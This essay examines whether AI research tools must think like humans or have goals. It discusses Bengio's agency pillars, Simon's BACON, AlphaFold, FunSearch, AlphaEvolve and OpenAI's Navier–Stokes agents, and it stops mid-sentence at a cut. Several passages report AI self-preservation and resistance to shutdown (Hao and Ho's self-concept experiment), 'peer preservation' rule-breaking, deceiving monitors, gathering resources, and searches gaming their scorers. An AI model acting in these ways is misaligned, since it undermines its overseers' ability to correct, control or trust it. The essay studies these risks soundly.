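# Must AI research tools think like humans, and must they have goals?

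## What do "human-like" and "agency" mean for a research tool?

Automated research is the use of computer programs to do work that scientists would otherwise do, from reading the literature to proposing and testing hypotheses. Some programs do one narrow job, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Others run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and work through a whole project over many steps. People often assume that a machine able to do science must have a mind something like a scientist's and must pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI developers have pursued intelligence and agency together for decades, with human cognition as their model, and argues for separating intelligence from agency. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what "human-like"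 and "agency" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### The stages of research

A research project usually involves choosing a problem, reviewing what others already know, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and judging the results. If an experiment fails, researchers may return to the choice of problem. A tool may cover one stage or all of them, and the stages require different abilities. A literature review involves reading and summarising, while an experiment requires someone or something to act on the physical world. Choosing a problem means deciding what is worth knowing, which looks like having a preference.

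*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a future in which machine reasoning is abundant, and another hypothesis or analysis takes few resources compared with the experiment needed to test it. The scarce things would then be good questions, contact with the physical world, judgement about which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that can be held accountable for decisions. The paper also raises the objection that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, because both involve reasoning. This seems partly right. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a question needs, but some questions will still need at least one.

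Judging results has a standard mathematical form, called Bayesian inference. A theory's prior probability is the probability a person or program gives it before seeing the data. Its likelihood is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the rival theories' probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior probability:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

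Suppose a chemist gives mechanism A a 10% chance of explaining how a catalyst works and mechanism B a 90% chance. An experiment then produces a result that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. Multiplying each mechanism's initial probability by the probability of the result gives 0.08 for A and 0.09 for B, so the probability of A rises from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or about 47%.

Bengio and colleagues base the prior on simplicity, so a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, and the data must favour it by more than that factor to make it the more probable of the two. The bit count depends on the language in which the theories are written, and how to choose that language is an open question. To make a prediction, the system averages the theories' predictions,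 weighted by their posteriors. If two theories each have a posterior of 50% and only one implies that a compound is toxic, the forecast of toxicity is 50%. A system that had settled on one theory would report something close to 0% or 100%. Nothing in this calculation refers to a goal or to the way people think.

### How developers make a language model

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, developers feed an enormous amount of human-written text to a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network is good at predicting what a human writer would put next.

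Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, a scoring process grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the general form of the method, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

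where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Pretraining favours whatever people wrote. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, even if no person would have got there in the same way. Bengio and colleagues see a separate danger in each: imitation may pass on human flaws, while reward maximisation may produce goals that differ from the ones the developers intended.

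No one writes down how the model should solve a problem in either phase. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as learning their own strategies, which are spread over billions of computations for every word and are hard for developers to read. So we can't tell how human-like a language model is from how developers make it.

### Three kinds of mind-likeness

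An AI system can resemble a human mind in the steps of its thinking, in its motives, or in being a single lasting self with a point of view. It can have one of these without the others.

One sense of "human-like" concerns the steps of thought. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of introductory university lecture slides, sorts definitions of AI into four categories: systems that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans or act rationally. This scheme rightly separates thinking from behaviour, because good results alone cannot show that a machine reached them the way a human would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about performance in general, and adds that people attribute human qualities to machines because of natural language, an emotional tone or a pair of eyes.

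The developers of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found that it played better as they removed human input, according to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher. It is harder to say how human-like language models are. Their written reasoning often reads like a person's, as one would expect from their training data, but they learn from far more text than any human could read, and the computation that produces the words may work differently from human thought.

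Language models may have traces of human motives, such as curiosity, ambition, loyalty and the fear of death, because in pretraining they learn to predict text full of people acting on them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives may explain "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behaviour does nothing for the user's goal and puts the model at risk, so it is hard to explain as a means to that goal. However, Chai and Railton point out that evolution selected humans for pro-social feeling and that AI agents have no such history. A model might acquire some human drives without the restraints that normally accompany them.

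A human scientist has a lasting self, with one body, one continuous memory and one career to protect. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) explains that a chatbot usually runs on one set of weights that serves many conversations at once. Each running process ends, and outside software stores the memories and reassembles the apparent speaker each time. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this. Jonathan Birch holds that no continuous mind stands behind a chatbot's character, because several models may take part in producing that character in one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) contest this view. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that a user talks to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware.

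The question has practical consequences even if nobody settles the philosophy. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate copies of five openly available models, each copy on one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each answer, filtered so that none stated or implied a desire, an intention or a value judgement. They then gave the models written scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of those five things.

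Teaching models only a description of themselves was enough to change what they chose to protect. Copies that had learned "I am my weights" rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Copies that identified with the running process refused to end it 52 points more often, while those that identified with a goal refused to replace it only 8 points more often. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell, so the training had not made the models more resistant to change in general. Copies that identified with their weights also approved a shutdown 74% of the time when an identical deployment would continue elsewhere, compared with 47% for the originals. The models were choosing among labelled options in a text scenario, and a model with real control over a computer might behave differently.

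### What makes a system an agent

The classical account of a rational agent comes from decision theory. Such an agent acts as though it has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as numerical utilities, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. Real systems only approximate this, so Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and base it on three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances.

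Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, through learning, memory and reasoning.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, a later restatement by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in Bengio's group, contrasts a bathroom scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails, query databases and execute code. A person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, has no affordances in this sense. A program that only prints answers still has some, because people may act on them.

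Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to pin down. For Bengio and colleagues a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. In practice one can ask how far a system's behaviour makes sense as the selection of whatever brings about some outcome. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns under the usual log-likelihood score does not, and a little algebra shows why. Say the true chance that a scan shows a tumour is p, and the classifier reports q. Its expected score is

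p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. The data alone fix the best answer. Now count the tumour cases double. The best report becomes 2p/(1 + p), so that a true chance of 50% comes out as 67%. Somebody's preference has entered the machine, possibly for a good medical reason, and the data no longer determine the output.

By the same reasoning, a language model fresh from pretraining is not goal-directed, since it only matches the distribution of human text. Developers can make it goal-directed through reinforcement learning. They can also do so without changing the weights, by writing a scaffold that puts a goal into the model's input at every step. A scaffold is ordinary program code that controls when the model runs and how its outputs are used. A research agent is a language model with a scaffold and tools that works through a research task over many steps.

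Bengio's group claims that the dangers of uncontrolled AI require all three pillars. According to the 2025 paper, eliminating any one would mitigate most of the risk of losing control. The later restatement makes the milder claim that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. Bengio's design, the Scientist AI, would keep intelligence and restrict the other two.

Chai and Railton divide the ground more finely. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

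1. representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours available to it;
2. goal-directedness, which includes putting internal resources to work towards a goal;
3. expectation, or assigning expected values to possible behaviours;
4. decision-making;
5. planning and self-monitoring over time;
6. learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened;
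7. autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control.

The result is an "agential profile" rather than a single score. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor has such a profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, though both profiles are low.

The two lists do not quite match. Affordances have no entry of their own among the seven capacities, so a brilliant planner with no means of acting could still rate highly on them. The mismatch over learning matters more. Chai and Railton treat learning as part of agency, because acting on an expectation always tests it, and they write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." If inquiry always requires agency, a research tool without agency is close to a contradiction. Bengio and colleagues, however, think understanding can grow without any preference about how the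 world turns out. A third scheme, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), leaves out intelligence and measures agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. This is useful to a regulator, who may want to limit agency without limiting ability.

### Why goals worry people

Most of the concern about agency comes from instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal. A research agent looking for a better battery material would fail if somebody switched it off, and more computing power and access to more laboratories would help it succeed. A capable planner could work this out from the task alone, without malice or any human feeling about death. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, control over the environment, knowledge and self-improvement among such subgoals, and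 Chai and Railton add that agents may deceive those who monitor them or quietly channel resources to themselves.

The argument shows what would be useful to a system with a goal, but not how strongly any particular system will pursue it. A chess engine, for example, is built to win but has no representation of its own off switch. The worry grows as systems become more capable. In the conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio said that researchers were observing more deception and self-preservation as AI systems got better at reasoning and planning.

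Such observations do not show why a model behaves as it does. A model that resists shutdown may have worked out that staying on would help it complete its task. It may instead be imitating the human fear of death, or it may have learned a description of itself that treats the shutdown as its end, like the models in Hao and Ho's experiment. Only the first explanation, planning, does not require the model to resemble a human mind.

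Mind-likeness and agency are therefore separate scales, and familiar systems combine them in odd ways. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count AlphaFold, the best-known protein-structure predictor, as an agent, because it only makes predictions. At the far end is an emulated human brain, a hypothetical program that would reproduce one person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. The placements here are rough, and the language model's is the most disputable.

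| System | Mind-likeness | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low | Very low: it outputs a structure and people decide what to do with it |
| Chess engine | Low: no human motives and no self | Low: strongly goal-directed, but only on the board |
| Language model answering one question | Mixed: human-sounding reasoning, possible traces of human motives, no clear lasting self | Low to moderate: training may give it preferences, but its only action is the answer |
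| Research agent | Mixed, like the language model it runs on, though stored notes give it more continuity | High: it pursues a set result over many steps, with tools |
| Emulated human brain | High in steps of thought, motives and sense of self | As high as the original person's if it has ways to act, and very low if it has none |

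## Must a machine think like a scientist to make discoveries?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers of science for much of the twentieth century usually held that philosophy could analyse how scientists justify an idea, but not how anyone comes to have one. They left the second question to psychologists. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, disagreed. With Pat Langley and other colleagues, he wrote programs that rediscovered famous scientific laws, and he took their success as evidence that discovery requires no special mental gift.

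### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

Simon argues in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that scientists are problem solvers, and that if this is true, we don't need a separate theory of discovery. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) describe problem solving as a search in which the solver produces candidate solutions, tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Experts have "strong methods", techniques fitted to the subject that lead almost directly to an answer. In a new area there are only "weak methods", general rules of thumb that make trial and error less wasteful. Simon and his co-authors conclude that revolutionary science looks more like a novice's fumbling than an expert's fluent work, because no one is yet an expert in the new area.

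The program BACON, named after Francis Bacon, applies weak methods to tables of numbers. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program proposes as a law that the quantity is constant. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. Each result becomes a new column, which the program treats like the original data.

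Suppose the table lists each planet's distance from the Sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P, in years. D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. That falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This new quantity rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again:

(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
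| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

The last column is constant, apart from tiny discrepancies that the program ignores. The cube of a planet's distance is therefore proportional to the square of its period, which is Kepler's third law.

A few more rules let the program discover much more. For a gas, it holds the amount and the temperature fixed and finds that pressure times volume is constant. It then treats that constant as data and varies the temperature, and later the amount, until it reaches the ideal gas law. In another test, the data came from pairs of blocks joined by a stretched spring. When an experimenter lets go, the blocks accelerate at different rates, and the ratio of the rates is always the same for a given pair. BACON gave each block a number based on its ratio with block A, such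 as 1.2 for block B and 0.8 for block C. Dividing 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.667, which is the ratio for B and C together, and the same method works for the other pairs. Each number is the block's mass relative to A, which was not among the measurements.

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave 14 people the same planetary data as BACON, without saying what the columns were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So the program's steps resemble those of a person who has a table of numbers but doesn't know what they refer to.

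However, the programme never depended on this resemblance. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) wrote in *The Search for Regularity* that they wanted methods sufficient for making discoveries and did not aim to explain the historical details. The version of BACON they describe works differently from the earlier one. The user suggests a general form for the law, such as y = ax + b. The program starts with values of 1, 0 and −1 for a and b, adjusts them by 0.5, then by 0.25 and so on, and keeps the combinations that best predict the data. Few people would try this in their heads, yet it also leads to the ideal gas law. Simon's thesis that discovery is only search therefore supports the case for unhuman discoverers, because a machine can search in any way that works.

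### What the programmers had already done

As *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out, Kepler had lists of where the planets appeared in the sky, as seen from the Earth, rather than a table of distances and periods. He had to guess that distance and period were the quantities worth working out. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticized AI researchers for starting from hand-coded descriptions of a situation and so skipping the process of making sense of it, with BACON as a leading example.

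The programmers' own reports give this complaint some support. BACON found the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray on either side of a surface, but it was given the sines of the angles, and thinking of the sine is a large part of finding that law. Simon and colleagues admitted that BACON had discovered nothing new to science, and that until such a program did, a critic could say its programmers had supplied the knowledge. They knew of no formal test for that charge, so they could only look through the program for assumptions made to fit the answer. They thought it reasonably free of them.

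Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, generalize the complaint by distinguishing what they call the easy and hard problems. In the easy problem, a scientist has already decided what goes into a function, what should come out, and how to score the output, though finding a good function may still take years of engineering. The hard problem is deciding what the problem is, which means specifying both the domain of phenomena that a theory should explain and the constraints that existing knowledge places on the theory. Scientists seldom do this only once, because they change the question when they find a contradiction or a new result that doesn't fit.

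The discovery of oxygen shows the difference. STAHLp, a program by Langley and Donald Rose, starts from two premises. The first, from the old theory of combustion, is that mercury consists of a powder called calx and a fiery substance called phlogiston. The second, from an experiment by Joseph Priestley, is that calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together they imply that calx consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas, which is a contradiction. STAHLp traces this to its source and resolves it with the smallest change, adding the gas to the mercury side of the first premise.

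Antoine Lavoisier had a harder time. Most chemists on the European continent did not think that air could combine chemically with other substances. He had to treat air as a possible ingredient, measure it routinely before and after reactions, and use the balance of total weight as a working tool. He also had far more than two facts to deal with, and some were misleading. For example, there was a good deal of inconclusive or negative evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight when heated.

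Modern successes have also relied on human choices of this kind. The original protein-folding problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its final shape. The designers of AlphaFold 2 set aside the folding process and tried to predict only the final shape. This let them use huge databases of related sequences, which contain information about the final shape but not obviously about the process. Battleday and Gershman give the designers much of the credit for restating the problem so well.

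Battleday and Gershman propose studying scientists because, when their paper was written, people were the only intelligent systems able to solve the hard problem. They suggest examining the history of great discoveries, observing working laboratories and running large online experiments, then trying to turn the findings into algorithms. Studying the only working example is sensible, but its success doesn't rule out other ways to solve the problem. Their verdict on machines also dates from 2024, early in the history of research agents.

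The argument has a more practical limit. A tool that solves only the easy problem can still be extremely useful if someone else chooses what it works on. The hard problem matters for automating research from beginning to end.

### Causal models and intuitive theories

Gershman had been more definite about what machines might need to borrow from people in an earlier paper with Brenden Lake and others, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that human learning depends on causal models, which represent how the world produces what we observe, and that recognising patterns is not enough. They also gave a large role to intuitive theories, the assumptions about physical objects and other people's minds that children have very early in life. With these assumptions, a child can learn a new concept from a handful of examples.

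Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, makes a similar case for science in particular. He relies on computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. The lowest level is association, knowing which things occur together. The next is intervention, knowing what happens when someone changes one of them. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if things had been different.

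Simon and colleagues illustrate this with Ohm's law. Voltage, resistance and current have a fixed relationship, but the equation alone doesn't show which depends on which. An experimenter can swap the battery and watch the current change, but can't alter the battery by directly adjusting the current. Someone who knew only the association could predict the circuit's readings without knowing how to increase the current.

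Duraisamy thinks that enlarging a model and its training data will never close this gap, because passive data contain only correlations. That seems too strong for a system trained on scientific papers, which often report what happened when people intervened. The objection is stronger where no one has done the relevant experiment. Duraisamy's example is Michael Faraday, who discovered electromagnetic induction in the laboratory and could not have deduced it from equations that didn't yet exist.

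Scientists and machines could both need causal models without having to think alike. A causal model can be a set of equations with arrows showing what influences what, and a computer can use it without reasoning as a human would. Intuitive theories are more distinctively human, but they are easier to replace. Any learner needs some assumptions to go beyond its examples, and Duraisamy suggests building in conservation laws and other known physics. For many subjects, these may be better than a child's assumptions. Physicists have had to overcome many of those childhood assumptions, such as the idea that heavy things naturally fall faster than light ones.

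### Does a discovery need a discoverer's mind?

Some philosophers would not call a machine's result a discovery even if it was true, new and important. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call them cognitivists because they think discovery depends on what goes on in the discoverer's mind. The capacities they cite are competence in the field, reflection on that competence, and broad knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman hold that all of these usually accompany human discovery but that none is essential to discovery itself.

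Cognitivists can point to persuasive cases. In 1974 farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers buried near the tomb of China's first emperor. In 2004 palaeontologists in the Canadian Arctic uncovered *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals. They had spent years looking for such a creature, and knew which rocks to search and roughly what it should look like. Most people would say the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers did not. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini explains this difference with a competence principle, under which a finding is a scientific discovery only if it is linked to the finder's competence in the field.

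Duede and Friedman's main counterexample is the discovery of the first pulsar, an object in space that sends out regular pulses of radio waves. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed some "scruff" on the paper chart from a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it or tell whether it was consistent with astrophysical theory. She collected more data and took it to Antony Hewish, and others later explained its importance to her. Hewish shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, and Duede and Friedman take the anger over Bell Burnell's exclusion as a sign that people rightly regard her as the discoverer.

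Bell Burnell's discovery supports a weaker conclusion than Duede and Friedman want. She may have lacked the theory, but she had the competence to recognize the telescope's normal output and see that one trace didn't belong. Ganapini's principle also covers groups, and Bell Burnell and Hewish had plenty of expertise between them. More importantly, Duede and Friedman themselves attribute her persistence to her being inquisitive and motivated. Their case is therefore good evidence that a discoverer can manage without deep theoretical knowledge, but no evidence that one can manage without curiosity or some substitute for it.

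Duede and Friedman's own definition has a similar problem. They define discovering something as succeeding in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. The farmers don't qualify because they exposed the soldiers by accident. But people normally succeed *at* something they are trying to do. If accidents don't count because nobody was trying to find anything out, then the definition requires something close to a goal, even though it doesn't require expertise.

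Their machine example suggests that such a goal might be in the program that checks the machine's work. The task was to pack items, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote candidate packing rules, a checking program scored them, and the best went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, this produced a new rule that did better than the standard ones. People had written a target into the checking program, but nothing in the system reflected on its own competence or had a general command of mathematics.

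Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, objects on different grounds. She sees science as a social enterprise whose authority rests on human abilities, values and ways of living, and in which researchers create knowledge through skilled practice and debate. She says that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge on its own and only lets researchers analyse existing information more efficiently. A thought experiment by Duede and Friedman challenges this view. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold predicting a protein structure that no human technique could have found, and an automated process designing a successful baldness cure around it. It would be strange to say that the structure contributed to the cure but remained undiscovered.

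Buccella is more convincing about science as an institution. A community of researchers has to decide which claims deserve attention, and it helps if whoever makes a claim can explain why it matters. Duede and Friedman accept this. They say that the capacities they have ruled out as requirements for discovery are still useful, for example in signalling which results are worth following up, and that institutions will need substitutes for them if machines make more of the discoveries. This is a reason to want explanations from some part of the system, but the part that finds the result doesn't have to think like a person.

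### Functions and human ways of performing them

Hiroaki Kitano of Sony AI has proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to develop AI systems by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop where he spoke, Kitano considers it an open question whether such a system would behave like the best human scientists or have a different form of intelligence. If it would behave like them, one way to build it would be to identify the approaches that have worked for people and reproduce them. He compares present-day research to manufacturing before the Industrial Revolution, limited by how fast individuals can work.

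Krenn and Champion (2026), in the *Daedalus* essay *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, think that machines must recreate traits such as curiosity, creativity and understanding to do science on their own. They suggest avoiding the question of whether machines must think like scientists by defining these traits in terms that apply equally to people and machines, and that a computer can calculate. For understanding, they start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. This definition doesn't mention human psychology, but the condition about not calculating is awkward to apply to a computer.

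Surprise is easier to define. One standard measure, called surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a result had in advance. Another, Bayesian surprise, measures how far the result changes one's beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = sum over theories of posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

The chemist's experiment in the earlier example raised the probability of mechanism A from 10% to 47% and lowered that of mechanism B from 90% to 53%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.47 × log₂(0.47/0.10) + 0.53 × log₂(0.53/0.90), or about 0.65 bits. The result had a probability of 0.17 beforehand, so its surprisal was about 2.6 bits. If the result had a probability of 0.17 under both mechanisms, its surprisal would be the same, but the Bayesian surprise would be zero because the chemist would have learned nothing about which mechanism was right. A program that looks for Bayesian surprise will therefore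 select informative experiments over those with merely improbable results.

Programmers have a rough equivalent for curiosity too. They reward a program for taking actions whose consequences it predicts badly, and programs trained this way can play many computer games without using the game's score. But a program with no other reward might watch something random forever, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. Krenn and Champion admit that such formulas don't capture what curiosity or surprise feels like, and they leave open whether some of these emotions require a living body.

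Their approach depends on separating a function from the human way of performing it. Researchers need to keep working on a problem for a long time, and a scaffold can produce this persistence by calling the model in a loop until the work is finished. Krenn and Champion note that awareness of death motivates some scientists, and they ask whether an artificial lifespan might motivate machines too, but the loop works without any attitude to death. Much the same is true of the other supposed requirements. Research may well need causal models, a memory for failed attempts and some way of ranking problems, and Lake, Duraisamy, and Battleday and Gershman mostly argue for functions like these. They give little reason to think that a machine must perform them by following human steps, and even less to think that it needs human motives or a lasting self.

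Some stage of research may work only when done the way humans do it. No one has shown this for any stage, but the best candidate is probably choosing which problem to study.

### Can anyone write down research taste?

Experienced researchers have a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Battleday and Gershman point out that a good supervisor teaches students what matters, which phenomena are interesting and which explanations count. If anyone could write this knowledge down as rules, a machine could follow them.

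Douglas Lenat tried something like this in the 1970s with AM, a program that explored mathematics. Simon and colleagues describe how it began with more than a hundred concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. A concept scored well if, for instance, it was connected to other interesting concepts, or if examples of it were neither too easy nor too hard to find. AM added up the points and always worked on the most promising task, with no more definite goal. In about an hour of computing, it went from sets to the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes, and conjectured that every number is a product of primes in exactly one way. It could not prove its conjectures, and mathematicians already knew the important ones, but a written list of preferences had led it through the subject in a sensible direction.

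Such lists have been hard to find outside elementary mathematics. Krenn helped build SciMuse, which generates research ideas, and asked more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found its suggestions. He and Champion report that, even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

Machines might still be able to learn research taste. At the workshop where Kitano spoke, according to the National Academies, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati distinguished tasks whose rules people can state, such as chess, from tasks whose rules they cannot, such as recognising what is in a picture. AI has made great progress on the second kind by learning from data. Machines might learn research taste the same way, from ratings, published papers and records of abandoned projects. Students also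 seem to acquire much of their taste from examples, and few could state it as rules.

A machine that learns taste from researchers' judgements will pick up some of their preferences, including their fashions and blind spots, even if it reaches its own judgements by different steps. Krenn and Champion describe an alternative in which programs try different rules for doing science in simulated worlds and keep those that lead to the best discoveries about those worlds. This might produce methods that no human scientist has thought of. But someone must still decide how to measure which discoveries are better, and Krenn and Champion warn that the programs may learn to exploit that measure.

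## How human-like are the systems now making discoveries?

Several AI systems have now made discoveries that scientists and mathematicians value, and some work much more like humans than others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has almost nothing in common with a scientist at work. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve computer programs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best versions. OpenAI's language-model agents prove theorems, sometimes in very large teams, and they read the literature, try out ideas and write to each other much as mathematicians do.

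### AlphaFold

A protein's shape largely determines its function. Experimenters can find the shape by, for example, firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which may take months or years. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the protein's amino acids alone. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) explains how.

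The program first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If the amino acid at position 80 tends to differ between two species whenever the one at position 12 does, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match. A neural network then passes information back and forth between the lined-up sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It also compares positions in threes, since if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. Finally, the network starts with all the amino acids in one spot, as separate pieces, and moves and turns them into place. It repeats the process a few times to refine the structure, and estimates how accurate each part is.

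A person could follow this outline. Biologists were already using correlated mutations to guess which positions touch, and the comparison in threes is ordinary geometry. But no person could compare thousands of sequences at once, and a chemist who wanted to know how a chain folds would be unlikely to start by breaking it into pieces. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, drops some of the specialised geometry. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step, as image generators do with pixels.

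AlphaFold has no human motives and no lasting self, and it learned nothing from human prose. But it depended on people for its training data, which included well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, add that people had formally stated the problem fifty years earlier, chose the test of success, and interpreted what the predictions meant for later work.

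### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Duede and Friedman's bin-packing example came from FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They also used it on the cap set problem. The 6,561 possible lists of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, can be treated as points in an eight-dimensional grid. The problem is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

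FunSearch looks for the points indirectly. People wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line, and FunSearch changes only the rule that sets the priorities. As with bin packing, a language model writes the rules and a program scores them. The model receives two earlier rules, with the better one second, and writes a third to continue the series. The system keeps several separate populations of rules so that one early success doesn't take over, and it occasionally replaces the weaker populations with copies of the best rules from the others.

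The new rules look like a programmer's work because the model learned from programmers' code. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the model made little use of information about the problem. They regarded it mainly as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea. Few mathematicians would work by collecting a million suggestions made with little understanding of the problem. FunSearch's output is easier for people to use than its method might suggest, because a program can show how it constructs the answer. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one program's solution, used it to narrow the search, and got a better result.

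AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2025, gives the language model more context and lets it edit whole files of code. The prompt can include an explanation of the problem along with earlier programs and their scores. One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices, using as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

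Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Results got worse without the explanation of the problem, and also without the evolutionary loop. AlphaEvolve therefore seems to benefit both from something like a programmer's understanding and from a longer search than any programmer would have the patience to do. The automatic scorer has to be hard to game, because such a long search tends to find and exploit its errors.

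### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid under a smooth outside force.

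People at OpenAI made the main strategic decisions. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on September 1 that others had solved two of the prize problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem, so that some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best insights from each group and pass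 them to the others.

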